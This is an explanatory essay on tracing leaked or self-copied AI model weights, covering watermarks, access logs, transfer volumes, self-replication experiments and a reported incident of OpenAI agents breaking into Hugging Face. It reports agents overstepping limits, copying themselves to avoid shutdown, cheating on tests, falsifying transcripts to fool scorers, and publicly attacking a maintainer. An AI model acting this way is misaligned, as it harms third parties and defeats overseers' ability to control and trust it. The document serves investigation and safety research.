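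In experiments, the researchers identified the right recipient every time among as many as 10,000. They could also read the mark without the file, recovering 234 of 240 codes in full from only the text of the answers to 128 questions. This would let a developer trace a copy running on a server it could not examine, which an ordinary fingerprint cannot do.

### What removes a recipient's mark

Some marks disappear by accident. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one kind of mark, made by teaching the model secret replies to secret prompts. Merging quickly erased that kind and another. In *FPEdit* (2025), marks faded as the researchers mixed in a larger share of an unmarked model. The marks of Liu and colleagues were more durable and survived fine-tuning and quantisation well. Deleting a quarter of the experts in the marked layers made the router's choices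 harder to read but left the mark legible in the weights.

People can also remove a mark deliberately. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their mark survives normal processing but not deliberate removal by a recipient who knows how it works. The developer could then still recognise the file as an unauthorised copy, but not identify the leaker. Several recipients can also average their copies to obscure their marks. Using their standard code with 10,000 recipients, Liu and colleagues could reliably identify the members of such groups of up to five. They identify nobody when the evidence is ambiguous, which seems right because a false accusation could harm an innocent customer.

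A missing mark is hard to interpret, because somebody may have erased it or the file may have come from an unmarked original inside the company.

An intact mark identifies the recipient whose copy was taken, but not the person or agent who took it. Miqu's watermark would have had the same limit. A developer could also mark the copies in its own data centres. If Alder, the invented company whose weights ended up in Rotterdam, had done this, the mark might show that the file came from its research computers rather than those serving customers, and Alder would then know which logs to read.

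### What moved the file

An access log typically records the time, the account, the file and what the account did with it. Network equipment can record how much data went from one machine to another. If a company has kept both records, it can often work out when the weights left and where they went. But companies delete logs after a while, and some never record each time an account reads a file.

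The size of the weights makes a transfer easier to find. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. Quantising the model to four bits per weight would halve both times.

This arithmetic can rule out some explanations. Suppose Alder's model is that size. The copying began on 24 February, and by 3 March the copy was running and had broken into the pharmacy's system. The transfer must have taken less than seven days, so the connection averaged more than 13 megabits per second. A branch office's 10-megabit connection would have been too slow to be the route.

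Volume records are also the best evidence that the weights did not leave. If the machines with access to the weights sent only 50 gigabytes to outside addresses in the relevant period, a terabyte of weights cannot have left over the network. After the July 2026 break-in, publishing such a total would have partly answered the demand that OpenAI show its weights had not been taken. The total has to cover the whole period and be broken down by machine and destination, because a terabyte is a small part of what a large data centre sends out. It cannot be used to rule out the spread of an agent that copies only its text files.

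If the weights turn up elsewhere but complete network records show no transfer, a person probably carried them out on a drive, since a model can't do that itself. This is one of the few cases in which transfer records are fairly clear evidence that a person took the weights, but it depends on the records being complete.

Even when the weights left over the network, the volume of data sent shows only that something of about the right size went out, and that could have been a collection of training data. The volume is also the same whether a person or a model started the transfer.

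### Why the account doesn't identify the culprit

Alder's access log might show that at 02:14 on 24 February, the engineer's account read the whole weight file and began sending it to an address in Rotterdam. That entry would fit all three explanations that Alder's report to California left open: the engineer sold the weights, someone stole her password, or an agent acted without instructions. If she sold the weights, she could have had her agent do the copying.

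The log entry would look the same whoever or whatever made the transfer, because it records only which account acted. The storage system checks that the credentials are valid but can't identify who or what supplied them. An agent working on an engineer's behalf often uses her credentials, since it needs the same files. The time of the transfer doesn't help much either, because an engineer asleep at 02:14 could have scheduled it the previous afternoon.

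If each agent had its own account, Alder could see from the log that the agent had copied the file and the engineer's account hadn't. But the log still wouldn't show whether the engineer or a hacker had told the agent to copy it.

Evidence of whether a person or the model initiated the transfer is in the harness, which can keep the user's instructions, the model's output and the commands the agent ran. If the record contains an engineer's instruction to "copy the weights to this address", a person directed the transfer. If it contains only a request to speed up a training program, followed by the agent's own plan to copy itself, the case for self-exfiltration is strong. Investigators would also have to check the web pages and documents the agent had read, because a hacker can hide instructions in them.

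The harness record may be incomplete, and people or agents with enough access can alter it. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in had to deal with falsified records. A copy on a separate system that neither the engineer nor the agent could write to would be much more convincing. So would matching records from different organisations, such as Alder's network log and the Rotterdam company's record of the data arriving.

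### What keeps the copy running

The developer's records mostly stop when the copy leaves its systems. To learn whether a person or the model keeps the copy running, investigators need evidence from the server where it now runs, including who rented the server, who logs in and what restarts the software after a crash. A criminal who logs in every morning to give the agent orders is operating the copy. If nobody has logged in for three months and the agent has been renewing the rental itself, that is good evidence of autonomous persistence.

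The customer named on a server bill may not be running the agent. An agent could rent the server with a stolen identity, or a person could rent it, start the agent and never return. Payment and login records therefore have to cover a long enough period to show whether a person is still involved.

| Trace | Whose model, or which copy | How it got out | What keeps it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching weights** | Very strong evidence of a shared origin | A copy is outside, but not who moved it | Nothing |
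| **Matching answers** | Moderate to strong evidence, though imitations can match | Not even that weights left, since the server may be forwarding questions | Nothing |
| **Recipient's mark** | Which recipient's copy it is, if the mark survived | Where the copy probably came from, but not who took it | Nothing |
| **Access log** | Which file an account read | Which account, but not whether a person or an agent was using it | Nothing |
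| **Outbound volume** | Only whether the size fits | Whether a transfer was possible, and when | Nothing |
| **Harness record** | Which files the agent handled | Whether anyone told the agent to copy them, if the record is complete | Any plans or orders for running the copy |
| **Receiving server's records** | Nothing, unless investigators can examine the file | When the data arrived and from where | Who pays and logs in, though the named customer may not be involved |

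## What self-replication experiments show

When the logs are equally consistent with someone stealing the model and the model copying itself, it helps to know whether the model was capable of making the copy. LLaMA was not, but since 2024 several research groups have tested whether newer models can copy themselves, and by 2026 the best models succeeded most of the time in simple conditions. Investigators can therefore no longer dismiss self-exfiltration as technically impossible. However, the researchers usually told the model to make the copy, and no closed model's weights left its developer in any of these experiments.

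### Testing each capability separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed RepliBench by working out what an agent would need to keep running on the internet without help. The institute identified four capabilities, including obtaining weights and keeping access to computers, and divided them into 20 families of tasks. To acquire resources, for example, an agent had to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, or fool a simple identity check with a fabricated selfie and ID card. To obtain weights, it had to copy them to another server past defences of varying strength. In the task closest to full replication, the agent had to set up copies of itself across a network, and the testers checked whether a copy could do the same.

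The institute tested seven models for its 2025 paper. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when the testers used the hardest version of each task. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time scores about 52 per cent. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening a cloud account, but a company guarding its weights might well notice the first few failures.

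The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they all failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic defences around weights and to set up copies that would last. This suggests that a model from early 2025 could have helped run a copy that someone else had stolen, but would probably not have escaped from a well-guarded data centre on its own.

UK AISI treats the results mainly as evidence of inability. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all doesn't show that it could put the steps together. But a low score may reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill, because some models reported finishing a task without having done anything, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

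*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, reports that self-replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025 in the institute's later measurements. It also reports that companies now give this capability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one level of stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. Question writers therefore can't count on either company announcing that a model has crossed such a threshold.

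### The Fudan University papers

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole replication process at once. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had made working copies of themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the Qwen agent in 90 per cent. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, objects that the researchers "didn't technically meet" METR's threshold for autonomous replication. But it accepts that their system copied both its weights and its harness and changed its approach after errors.

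A second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 32 models with ten trials each. A trial counted as a success only if both the model and its harness were running on the new machine and responded to a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a decent home computer, succeeded three times.

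The researchers' instruction began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance in the allocated container". A container is a sealed compartment that acts as a separate machine. The instruction also gave the agent the address and credentials it needed to obtain the container. The agent's own folder held the weights, a script for starting the model and a program for starting the agent. A sceptic could say that these agents had merely installed software, since computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence.

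Pan and colleagues answer that they gave the agents no procedure. An agent had to explore its own folder and work out what to run, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. They argue that earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind had failed to bring out what the models could do, and they published their own harness so that others could check. They say they used models that run locally because if an agent relies on a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can shut down both the original and the copy.

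That is a fair defence of the models' competence, and success rose with general ability (correlation about 0.69). But the researchers supplied the order, the credentials and the destination, the facts an investigator would need to tell a theft from a self-exfiltration.

### Palisade Research's copies of copies

In the Palisade study, Air and colleagues had agents break into the new machine, whereas the Fudan agents had permission to use it. A single prompt told the agent to get into a named server and install a complete copy of a model and its harness on it. The open-weight Qwen models copied the weights they were running on. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B from the machine they were working on. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

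| Model directing the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
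| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but in only about 15 per cent of all its runs. Refusals are weak protection against a determined person, because the researchers could get round the Qwen models' refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

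Opus 4 broke into the server in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6 broke in about as reliably and got 29 copies working. Nearly all the improvement therefore came after the break-in, in the ordinary system administration of moving a file of about 119 gigabytes and getting software to run on the destination machine.

A working copy can attack another server and install a new copy there, which can then do the same, a process called chaining. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second server and 6 per cent against a third, so the paper gives the model's success rate as a range of 6 to 19 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and successive copies spread from there to Finland and then to India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human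 involvement before the researchers stopped it.

Whether such a chain would keep going depends partly on how many attempts each copy gets. At a success rate of 6 per cent, a copy needs an average of about 17 attempts on suitable servers to produce one successor. If copies average less than one successor each, the chain eventually dies out.

Chaining also makes it harder to trace a running copy to the person who started it. Each copy in the test passed the original prompt to the next, so an investigator who seized the machine in India would have found a written instruction to replicate. But that instruction would have come from the copy in Finland, with nothing to show who first wrote it. If someone started a chain like this with stolen weights and then had no further involvement, the model would have left its developer through theft, but the later copies would be a case of autonomous persistence.

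The servers in the study were much easier targets than a well-run company's. Each had one simple weakness, no defensive software and graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts considered the results less dramatic than they sounded. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a laboratory is finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable hardware. The objection that the targets were easy has been somewhat weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers, although they didn't install copies of themselves there.

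### Whose weights the agents copied

Opus 4.6 copied another company's model, which the researchers had placed on the machine where it was working. It never moved Anthropic's weights, so the 81 per cent is not the chance that it can escape from Anthropic.

A closed model would also be much harder to move. Some of the largest probably have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per weight, 5 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes, about 42 times as much data as the Palisade agents moved. A model of that size also needs data-centre hardware to run.

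Air and colleagues suggest that a capable agent might avoid the problem by switching to a smaller model or training a new one on its own answers. Claude switched in its runs, which ended with a Qwen model installed in a harness and ready to work. If an agent running on Claude did this on a stranger's server, its task might continue there even though Claude's weights never left Anthropic.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can in principle reproduce by copying and mutating their own weights or by training a new model on text they generate. He considers training a successor to a large model technically and economically infeasible for now. If that changed, a model could in effect continue elsewhere without any file leaving its developer.

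### Worms that people released on purpose

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33, left it alone for seven days and repeated this 15 times. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

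The researchers had helped the model considerably. It kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so they gave it ready-made installation tools. With these, it installed a copy of itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. Every machine in the network had at least one weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

Only five of the machines were meant to be able to run the model. In the worm's design, a copy on a weaker machine contains only the harness and sends its prompts to a machine with a graphics processor. The number of infected devices could therefore be several times the number of copies of the weights. This matters for questions worded like the one about 50 devices. In a separate test, the worm set up a full copy, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts.

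Guan and colleagues tested whether the worm had spread by checking each machine directly for running copies and other traces, as investigators of a real case would have to. They didn't accept the worm's own logs as proof, because the worm could rewrite its code after taking over a machine.

In Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's researchers studied self-replication on cheaper hardware. They planted a worm on one of eight simulated devices and had it search for the other seven. Nolan reports that the worm reached all eight in four of five trials when it used GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Based on past trends, Anthropic expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by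 the end of 2026.

In another test, the researchers ran one of Google's small models by splitting it across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. An investigator who seized one box would have only a fragment of the weights, but that might still be enough to identify the model, since some tests can match individual layers.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his complaints that Anthropic's software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Kurtzer is right that these conditions made the task much easier, and his criticism is a good reason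 to doubt the forecast about household devices. It applies less to the studies by Palisade and Guan's team, whose agents had to break in.

### When nobody asked for a copy

A few researchers have tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes putting agents in charge of a group of servers under heavy demand, in a task that didn't mention replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents in similar conditions, and Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models attempted to replicate. But starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand. An agent that does this on its owner's servers may have exceeded its instructions while remaining under its owner's control.

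The second Fudan paper comes closer to self-exfiltration. In one scenario, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found signs that people planned to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report that agents sometimes responded by copying themselves to another machine so they could keep pursuing their goal. Nobody had told the agents to copy themselves, but the researchers had designed the scenario to test whether they would.

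Whether a model tries to copy itself depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025.

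These results suggest a reason for investigators to check whether, shortly before the weights left, the agent had read a plan to shut it down or retrain it. If it had, self-exfiltration becomes a more credible explanation. Theft would still be possible, because a thief could have written the plan to provoke the agent or mislead the investigation.

### Why the location of an open-weight copy proves so little

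Every copy that spread in the Palisade study was of an open-weight model. Finding such a model on a stranger's server is unremarkable, because its developer lets anyone download it, but finding a closed model there would mean that a copy had somehow got out.

Some of the Palisade agents worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the model was available on Hugging Face, and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the weights from the machine they were on. The receiving server's records would then show the same download that a hobbyist or a company might make. A fingerprint would only identify the model as Qwen, and a public file carries no mark to distinguish one recipient from another.

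Detection is difficult for similar reasons. Air and colleagues point out that large model downloads and busy graphics processors are routine at companies that work with AI. Each replication in their study took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. That is enough time for more than 200 consecutive copies.

With exit set aside, only the copy's operation remains to be judged. Suppose the police find Qwen3.6-27B sending spam from a hospital's server. A criminal may have installed it and still be giving it orders, or may have released a worm months ago and forgotten about it. Or a company's agent may have copied itself there during legitimate work without being told to. The weights would be identical in all three cases. Login and payment records could show whether a criminal is still involved. To tell a forgotten worm from the company's agent, the police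 would need the instructions given to the first agent, and the machine it ran on may no longer exist.

Private versions of open-weight models are an exception. A company may train a public model further and keep the result private, as some of Fireworks AI's customers may have done. If that version turned up on the hospital's server, its location would again show that a model had left its owner's control. But, as with miqu, only a comparison with the company's own file could distinguish it from a hobbyist's version of the same public model.

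## How investigators told AI agents from human attackers in real incidents

Hugging Face, the site where miqu appeared, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers, but it did not know whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. On 26 August, outside investigators published what the agents had been told to do and what they wrote while doing it.

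Three findings about this incident each came from different evidence: that an AI carried out the attack, that the AI belonged to OpenAI, and that nobody had directed it at Hugging Face. People often treat them as a single finding.

| Finding | Who reached it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **An AI carried out the attack** | Hugging Face, by 16 July | The pace and pattern of the recorded actions |
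| **The AI was OpenAI's** | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, on 20 July | Matching credentials, a server name and a shared storage account |
| **No person directed it at Hugging Face** | OpenAI and outside investigators, in reports of 26 August | The agents' instructions and their written reasoning |

### What pointed to an agent

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses an AI model to sort real alerts from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

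In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. One person could not type commands at that rate for so long, but an ordinary scanning program could go much faster, so the pace did not rule out a person running a script.

The failures were more informative, because a simple script repeats the steps its author wrote and gets stuck when they don't work. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the attacker kept trying new approaches until some of them worked. Hugging Face sees this as a strength of AI agents, which can test more routes than earlier attackers and replace failed ones faster. The attacker also worked from many short-lived sandboxes, and its command channel moved itself between public web services. Hugging Face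 thought the software looked like a harness built for security research. A large, skilled team with good automation could have produced most of these signs, but an agent was the more likely explanation.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, was struck that whenever the attacker issued a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it added an option that makes the service simulate the command without carrying it out. Carreira concluded that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". This is evidence about the attacker's conduct, but it does little to identify an AI, since a careful human attacker might do the same.

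On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had been used in the attack. It thought someone might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. It also wrote of "the attacker's agents" and reported the attack to law enforcement, which suggests that it suspected a human. That was reasonable, because a victim's records show the commands an agent ran but not the instructions it was given. A criminal who told an agent to attack Hugging Face and then let it run unattended could have left much the same log.

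### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, nothing at that point linked the alert to Hugging Face.

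The agents that set off the alert were attacking OpenAI's own systems. They ran on a different internal model and had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered its role in that attack partly because this second group of agents misbehaved six days after the first had finished.

OpenAI's investigators examined an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its intruder took them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

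The server name was the strongest of these three matches. The server belonged to OpenAI's internal research environment, so a coincidence is less likely. The matching credentials were weaker evidence because the agents had found many Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where any other intruder could have found them. OpenAI concluded from that match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The login for the storage account had also leaked publicly. Together, the three matches made it very likely that the attack had passed through OpenAI.

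They didn't quite show that OpenAI's agents were responsible, since a hacker who had broken into OpenAI could have used its server as a relay. The missing evidence came from the agents' transcripts, which record the instructions, commands and written reasoning from each agent's run. These transcripts contained the steps of the attack.

Hugging Face had traces of an unknown intruder, and OpenAI had records of agents whose victim it hadn't yet identified, so neither company could have matched the two so quickly alone. If OpenAI had not asked about the credentials, a resolver might have waited much longer to learn whose agents they were.

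OpenAI's staff had found it easier to tell agents from hackers. On 27 June, a security tool detected something probing the research network, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Staff had identified the source correctly both times but underestimated what the agents might do next.

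### Whether a person directed the attack

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

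The best evidence that no person directed the attack is in the agents' instructions. As far as the investigators could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Each agent was told to attack a particular test program through one specified flaw, and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. Breaking into another company went far beyond these instructions, and many agents recognised this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

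The agents also had a motive that required no human conspirator, which was to cheat on ExploitGym tasks they couldn't solve. Some hoped that Hugging Face's files would help. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven had expressed an interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring program. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for the solutions, but the two accounts are close, and in both the agents were trying to pass a test. The investigators caution that they had no time to check these classifications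 in detail.

Many agents received orders from other agents. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or an agreed division of labour. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was running. Someone who read a single transcript could therefore find an order to attack Hugging Face and wrongly conclude that a person had given it. An investigator has to trace an instruction back to the person or agent that first wrote it, as with the chain of copies in Palisade Research's experiment.

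A person could have posed as an agent and posted orders on the board, because the board did not verify identities. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically because of impersonation. To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93, traced six more to a particular agent or its script, and could not explain the last one. This makes a human ringleader unlikely, although the sample is too small to rule out a few human messages among more than 60,000.

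People still bear some responsibility for what happened. OpenAI's staff chose a hacking test, switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and restarted the tests after the trouble in early July. Nobody directed the agents at Hugging Face, but "no human involvement" would describe the incident poorly, and a forecasting question that used those words might resolve wrongly.

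### What the investigators could and couldn't check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the final set captured a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, it would have missed most of the evidence,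 including the falsified transcripts described below.

The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not run the main model, an internal research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test how the model behaved under different conditions, for example whether it would attack Hugging Face when every task was solvable.

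The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents, to read it for them. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. If the models had been cooperating to hide something, the investigators might have missed it.

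Hugging Face's analysis is a useful check because the company used its own logs and an unrelated model. An error or a lie by Sol could distort the account of why the agents attacked, but not the evidence of the break-in, which Hugging Face had already recorded.

### The transcripts that agents falsified

Agents deliberately falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. They thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

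The trick made a transcript show one command while the machine did something else. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this one. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7 per cent, because their search missed at least one known example and a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot.

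OpenAI says in its report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI meant other runs or other logs. It may have, because the statement comes in a passage about how models had gamed their tasks during training.

A command in a transcript is no longer enough to prove that the machine ran it. An agent that had mastered the trick could in principle copy a file while its transcript showed a harmless calculation. A human intruder with the same access might use the trick to blame an agent.

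However, agents had to take visible steps to set up the falsification, so an investigator can often find the point after which a transcript becomes unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning and wrote openly about cheating, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read that part. This openness makes their reasoning more useful as evidence here, but a model that expected investigators to read it might be less candid.

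Records held by another company are the best protection against falsified transcripts. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering at about that time that their stolen credentials had stopped working. An agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI would not have changed Hugging Face's records. This comparison would be harder if weights were stolen, because the only other record of the transfer might be on a server nobody had found.

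### Whether any weights left OpenAI

OpenAI's 38-page report doesn't state whether any model weights left the company's systems. It mentions the weights only when describing how the company contained the incident. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down everything using the family of internal research models involved and locked down their weights. It found one more saved version of a model in use and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the saved models to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them.

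These precautions are sensible whether or not a copy had got out. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect customer data and that it found no evidence of any internal program running a file that agents had tampered with, but it noticeably makes no similar statement about weights. OpenAI may have thought it too unlikely that a copy had got out to mention it, or its lawyers may have wanted to avoid a categorical denial.

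The essay that asked OpenAI to prove that no copy had got out argued that every company should have to prove this after every escape, even when the danger seems unlikely. Other industries that handle serious hazards have to make a detailed case for safety, not just say they are fairly sure nothing went wrong.

People who disagreed replied that agents' commands normally run on different machines from the ones that hold the weights, and that companies guard the weights more closely. In their view, the attack on Hugging Face gave little reason to think weight theft had become more likely.

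That argument is strong for the Hugging Face attack itself. The agents were trying to learn about a scoring program, and none of the seven motives that Wijk and colleagues list involves copying a model. The largest single download whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, and it came into OpenAI's systems from outside. A terabyte of weights would be nearly 1,400 times as large.

The events of 19 July are more worrying because the second group of agents gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines. They read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also opened new connections that could have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. OpenAI doesn't explain whether any of the secrets could have given access to stored weights, in which case keeping the weights on separate machines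 would have offered less protection.

The outside investigation can't settle this, because its period ended on 13 July and the extent of the security breach was outside its scope. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the report doesn't indicate whether those included anything about weights. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with the incident until 20 July. Because OpenAI took nine days to recognise a noisy attack on another company, not everyone will assume that it would have noticed a quiet transfer of weights.

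The weights probably stayed where they were. There is no sign that they left, the agents had no evident reason to take them, and OpenAI normally has strong commercial reasons to guard them. But OpenAI has not published the kind of evidence the essay called for, such as the total amount of data sent out by all the machines with access to the weights. In September, after OpenAI's report had come out, Metaculus forecasters still put the chance of a confirmed transfer at 7 per cent.

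### What could persist without the weights

Even if investigators proved that no model weights had been copied out, an agent with stolen credentials could keep running from a harness elsewhere. To find one, defenders would have to look for requests to the model from accounts or machines that had no legitimate reason to make them.

The incident offers some support for this worry. On 19 July, the second group of agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access, even though the two groups ran on different models and had separate tasks. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later wave of agents that rediscovered the message board and started using its system of signed messages. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 stores they had used for messages.

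Only notes and stolen keys persisted in these cases, and they did nothing until OpenAI started another agent that happened to find them. The attack depended heavily on OpenAI's own test runs. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators could not determine why the agents stopped. An agent with a harness elsewhere and a working supply of credentials might have continued. The published evidence contains no sign of one, so the incident is an autonomous break-in rather than a known case of autonomous persistence.

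### Two cases with different gaps in the evidence

While researchers at Alibaba were training an AI agent called ROME, security alerts showed suspicious traffic leaving the training servers. The team reportedly treated this at first as an ordinary breach. They changed their minds after comparing the times of the alerts with the training records and finding that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions, which included mining cryptocurrency although no task had called for it.

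For Alibaba, that one comparison was nearly enough to establish that an AI agent, not a human attacker, was responsible. The researchers knew whose agent it was and had its instructions. If the traffic had reached another company first, that company would have seen what Hugging Face saw, an intruder of unknown origin. A forecasting question that resolved on the first official description of the incident could then have counted ROME as a human attack.

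Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he turned down a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. The agent openly presented itself as an AI, but outsiders didn't know who ran it or whether that person had ordered the article.

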